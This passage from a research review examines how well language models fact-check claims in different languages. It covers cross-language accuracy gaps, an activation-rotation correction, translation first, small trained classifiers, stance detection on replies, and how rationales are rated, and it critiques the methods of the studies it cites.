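The models did best in Tamil, which has the least online text of the five languages. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o was right on 67.8% of the Tamil claims and 42.0% of the Spanish ones. Singhal and colleagues found that accuracy was lower in languages with more internet content, and they suggest that models are better at checking facts from memory in languages with less.

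Singhal and colleagues' data can't show this, because each language had different claims. The claims come from *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021), a dataset built from the work of fact-checkers in 25 languages. Fact-checkers in different countries choose different stories, so the Tamil claims may have been easier to judge. Some languages also had too few claims rated plainly true or false, so Singhal and colleagues added claims rated "mostly true" as true and "partly true/misleading" as false. A model could reasonably call a partly true claim true and be marked wrong. Their examples of such claims are in Spanish and Portuguese, two of the languages with low scores.

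Inconclusive answers explain only part of the gap between Tamil and Spanish. When GPT-4o gave a definite answer, it was still right 71% of the time in Tamil and 52% in Spanish. Finding out whether the language is responsible would require giving the model the same claims in both languages. Qazi and colleagues' comparison across 47 languages also didn't use the same claims in each language.

### The same claims in eight languages

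Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, ran that experiment in September 2026. They gave eight open models 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The instruction was in the language of the claim, but the answer had to be the English word TRUE or FALSE. The researchers took the scores the model gave those two words as its next word and used the difference as its score for the claim, rather than collecting written answers.

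Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If two true claims score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff score that separates the model's two answers. A model that answered FALSE to every Arabic claim could therefore still have a high AUROC if it gave the true ones higher scores.

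| Model | English | Average of the other seven | Lowest | Other seven, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.523 (Arabic) | 0.829 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.585 (Arabic) | 0.809 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.762 (Chinese) | 0.865 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.824 (Chinese) | 0.878 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.790 (Chinese) | 0.844 |
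| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.862 (Chinese) | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.642 (Arabic) | 0.840 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.820 (Chinese) | 0.883 |

English led on every model, by an average of 0.046 according to the paper. That figure may be slightly too low, because the published averages for DeepSeek appear to leave out Arabic, its worst language. Including Arabic, as the table does, raises the average lead to 0.050. Most of the lead comes from the two smallest models. Llama 3.2 3B was close to guessing in Arabic, while Qwen2.5 32B did nearly as well in the other languages as in English.

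The abstract describes the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but the appendix lists only encyclopedic ones. All 1,500 come from 18 sentence templates, and nearly three-quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. A typical false claim is that Croatia borders Bulgaria. The templates also produce faulty grammar in some languages. Polish nouns, for instance, lack the endings they need. Some of the gap could come from such errors, which a Polish speaker writing a real rumour wouldn't make.

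### When a model encodes the answer but doesn't give it

A model could score low in Arabic because it lacks the relevant fact or because it fails to use a fact it has. To distinguish between these explanations, Ahmad and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input (the numbers the model computes partway through processing a claim). They trained the probe on half the claims in each language and tested it on the other half.

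For Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.871, while the model's own answer scored 0.523. Across all eight models, the probe averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. The activations therefore contain slightly less information about the truth outside English, which accounts for about 0.026 of the gap between English and the other languages. The other 0.021 or so arises because the model's final step uses that information less well.

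A probe learns from labelled examples, though, and with so few templates it might pick up patterns that have little to do with knowing the fact. Its score shows that the activations separate true claims from false ones in this dataset, but not that the model could have explained why.

The correction, called RoSh, moves the activations for another language to where the English ones would be. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the model's final step uses only the first of two numbers. In English, true claims sit at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, true claims sit at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so only the second number separates them. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating clockwise by 90 degrees takes (4, 7) to (2, 1), the position of its English counterpart.

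Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same:

new activation = (old activation − average for the language) × R + average for English

R is a rotation (or a rotation with a reflection). The researchers calculated it from 750 claims in both languages, choosing the R that brought the two sets closest together. They applied the correction at up to three layers of the network and did not change the model's weights.

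Llama 3.2 3B's score on Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language improved. When the researchers scrambled the pairing of Arabic and English claims before calculating R, scores fell far below those of the uncorrected models, so the correction depends on pairing the claims correctly. The paper reports that the correction closed 75% of the gap on average. Including DeepSeek's Arabic results lowers that to about 68%.

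This is good evidence that missing knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap, at least for these facts. The result is less useful to someone checking rumours today, because the correction requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have. The experiment also covers only one-word verdicts with no written reasoning, and the largest model has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. A model that reasons at length might recover the same information without the correction, for example by restating the claim in English.

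### Translating the post first

If models do better in English, translating a claim before they judge it might help. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested this with Greek and Romanian. Two small models judged 190 claims in each language against the text of a professional fact-check, after GPT-4o mini had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. GPT-4o mini also translated the claims into English for the comparison.

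| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation helped both models in both languages, and it helped Llama 3.1 8B a great deal. This comparison uses the same claims before and after translation, unlike the one between Greek and English, so the gain can't come from easier claims.

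The improvement after translation might not come from better judgement, however. "Refuted" was the only answer counted as correct, so a model could raise its score just by rejecting more claims. Shah writes that only claims labelled "refuted" entered the calculation, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of all 190 claims, including the 81 German ones with other labels. The figures may therefore only record how often each model answered "refuted". Translation made the models reject more claims, but nobody can tell whether they rejected too many, because the test contained no true claims.

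Other results are mixed. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, a study of 25 languages by Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, summarises two from 2024. Zhang and others found that translating Chinese claims directly into English introduced mistakes, particularly with idioms, and that models trained on Chinese claims beat translation-based ones by over 10%. Cekinel and others found that translating Turkish claims into English for an English-trained model worked better than translating the other way, but that training on Turkish claims worked better still.

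As a compromise, an editor could give the model both the original post and its translation, and tell it to treat the original as authoritative. With the Turkish bridge post, the model would then still see the verb ending that marks hearsay. Having both versions also lets the editor catch mix-ups such as the one in Singhal and colleagues' list of sample claims, where a Portuguese sentence about early retirement appears beside an English one about mosquitoes.

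### Small trained models in many languages

An editor with enough labelled posts could skip prompting and train a small multilingual classifier. In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on X-Fact, using all 25 languages and seven labels from "true" to "false". XLM-R, a model with 270 million parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 57.7% after training on 19,079 claims. The best result from a large language model was 16.9%.

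The 16.9% came from a version of Qwen2.5 7B that the researchers had also fine-tuned, so that comparison isn't quite between training and prompting. The best prompted model, Mistral Nemo with seven examples and evidence, scored 14.8%. If the test claims had the same mix of labels as the training claims, always answering "false" would score about 8%, but it would be right on about 39% of the claims. The prompted models were right on 32% at most.

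The trained model, XLM-R, had an advantage because the test claims came from the same fact-checking sites as its training claims. Its score fell to 47.6% on claims from other sites and 43.2% on languages it hadn't trained on, though both scores are still far ahead of those of the prompted models. One result worth trying to replicate is that XLM-R scored 51.4% even when the researchers trained only its final layer, beating mT5, a larger model that they had trained in full.

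Some of the language models' errors were in the format of the answer. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, by Shcharbakova and colleagues, examined three fine-tuned models language by language and told them to give the label in English. Mistral Nemo failed to do so on 20% of the test claims, mostly by answering in the claim's own language, while Qwen2.5 failed on only two of 3,826. The failures clustered in Georgian, Arabic, Tamil and Hindi. A program that accepts only "false" rejects a correct answer in Arabic, so the low Arabic scores partly measure whether the models followed the instruction. Accepting a short list of translated labels would avoid this.

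These language models were all small. In *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, Amatya and Setty (2026) compared trained models with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The trained models belong to Factiverse, which sells fact-checking tools, and the paper describes the company's own product. Only one of the tests covered 114 languages, and in it the models decided whether a sentence was worth checking. In the second test, which covered 28 languages, they decided whether a passage of evidence supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. The table gives average macro-F1.

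| Model | Worth checking? (114 languages) | Evidence for or against? (28 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Factiverse's trained models | 0.728 | 0.621 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.749 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.679 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.474 | 0.602 |

A prompted model came first on both tests, but the top three on the second were too close to rank. The main argument for the trained models is their lower cost. Sorting 1,000 sentences cost Factiverse about a fifth of a cent on its own hardware, compared with 25 cents for GPT-5.2 and $4.35 for Claude Opus 4.6.

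The first test is weaker evidence about the world's languages than the number 114 suggests, because Google Translate produced the sentences from English and they contain none of the slang, hearsay markers or local references of real posts. Amatya and Setty therefore treat it as a stress test. They report that GPT-5.2 fell from 0.85 in English to 0.42 in Nepali, but their results table gives its English score as 0.618, so the size of the fall is uncertain. On the second test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than the trained model in a few languages, including Amharic, Akan and Hindi.

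Trained models have a clearer advantage on *MultiCW* (2026), a separate multilingual benchmark. They correctly judged whether a statement was worth checking about 92% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% for the best language models given no examples. Neither this task nor matching evidence to claims is the same as deciding whether a post is a rumour.

### Reading replies in nine languages

If the prompt includes replies, the model also has to work out which of them dispute the claim. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,516 pairs of posts and replies in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Native speakers gave each reply one of the four usual stance labels.

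Without examples, Gemma 2 9B reached a macro-F1 of 0.527, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 0.415 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.372. An XLM-R model that the researchers trained on English replies, artificial replies in all nine languages and unlabelled posts scored 0.474.

People found the task hard too. A third annotator joined whenever the first two disagreed, which, judging by the total number of annotations, happened for about 38% of the pairs. Annotators could also name a second-choice label when they were unsure. When the researchers accepted either choice, Gemma's score rose to 0.626. Some of the models' apparent weakness therefore comes from real ambiguity. For example, "So now they close it", under the bridge post, could be a complaint from someone who believes the story or a joke from someone who doesn't.

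### Do the written reasons get worse as well?

There is very little evidence on whether rationales, as well as labels, are worse outside English. CANDY documents many faulty rationales in Chinese but has no matching English set. Shah's study is the most direct source. In it, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 judged explanations written by two other models, rating each from 1 to 5 on political neutrality, cultural fairness, fairness about language, logic, and use of the evidence. The table averages the ratings across both judges and both models that wrote the explanations. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, come closest to measuring whether the reasons support the verdict.

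| Claims | Total, out of 25 | Logic | Use of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.95 | 3.43 | 3.88 |
| German | 17.55 | 3.28 | 3.58 |
| Greek | 15.40 | 2.80 | 3.13 |
| Greek, translated | 16.95 | 3.10 | 3.45 |
| Romanian | 13.48 | 2.45 | 2.60 |
| Romanian, translated | 15.08 | 2.63 | 3.15 |

The ratings fall in the same order as Llama's accuracy, and translation recovers part of the loss. In Romanian, translation improved the use of evidence much more than the logic. Shah also rated 60 of Llama's explanations by hand before seeing the judges' scores, and got 17.7 for English, 17.5 for German, 15.5 for Greek and 12.4 for Romanian.

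The judges could see the verdicts, though, and the models got far more of them wrong in Greek and Romanian. An explanation for a wrong verdict will usually look worse, so the ratings may only reflect the differences in accuracy. The judges may also read Romanian less well than English, and the claims again differed between languages. The judges were not very sensitive to bad evidence either. When Shah altered key details in the evidence, Llama's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to 17%, but DeepSeek-R1's rating of Llama's explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5.

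A better test would start with the same posts in two languages and keep only those the model judged correctly in both. Bilingual readers would then check the rationales without knowing which language the model had worked from. For the Turkish bridge post, they would look especially at the source field to see whether the model recorded that the writer was passing on what someone else had said.
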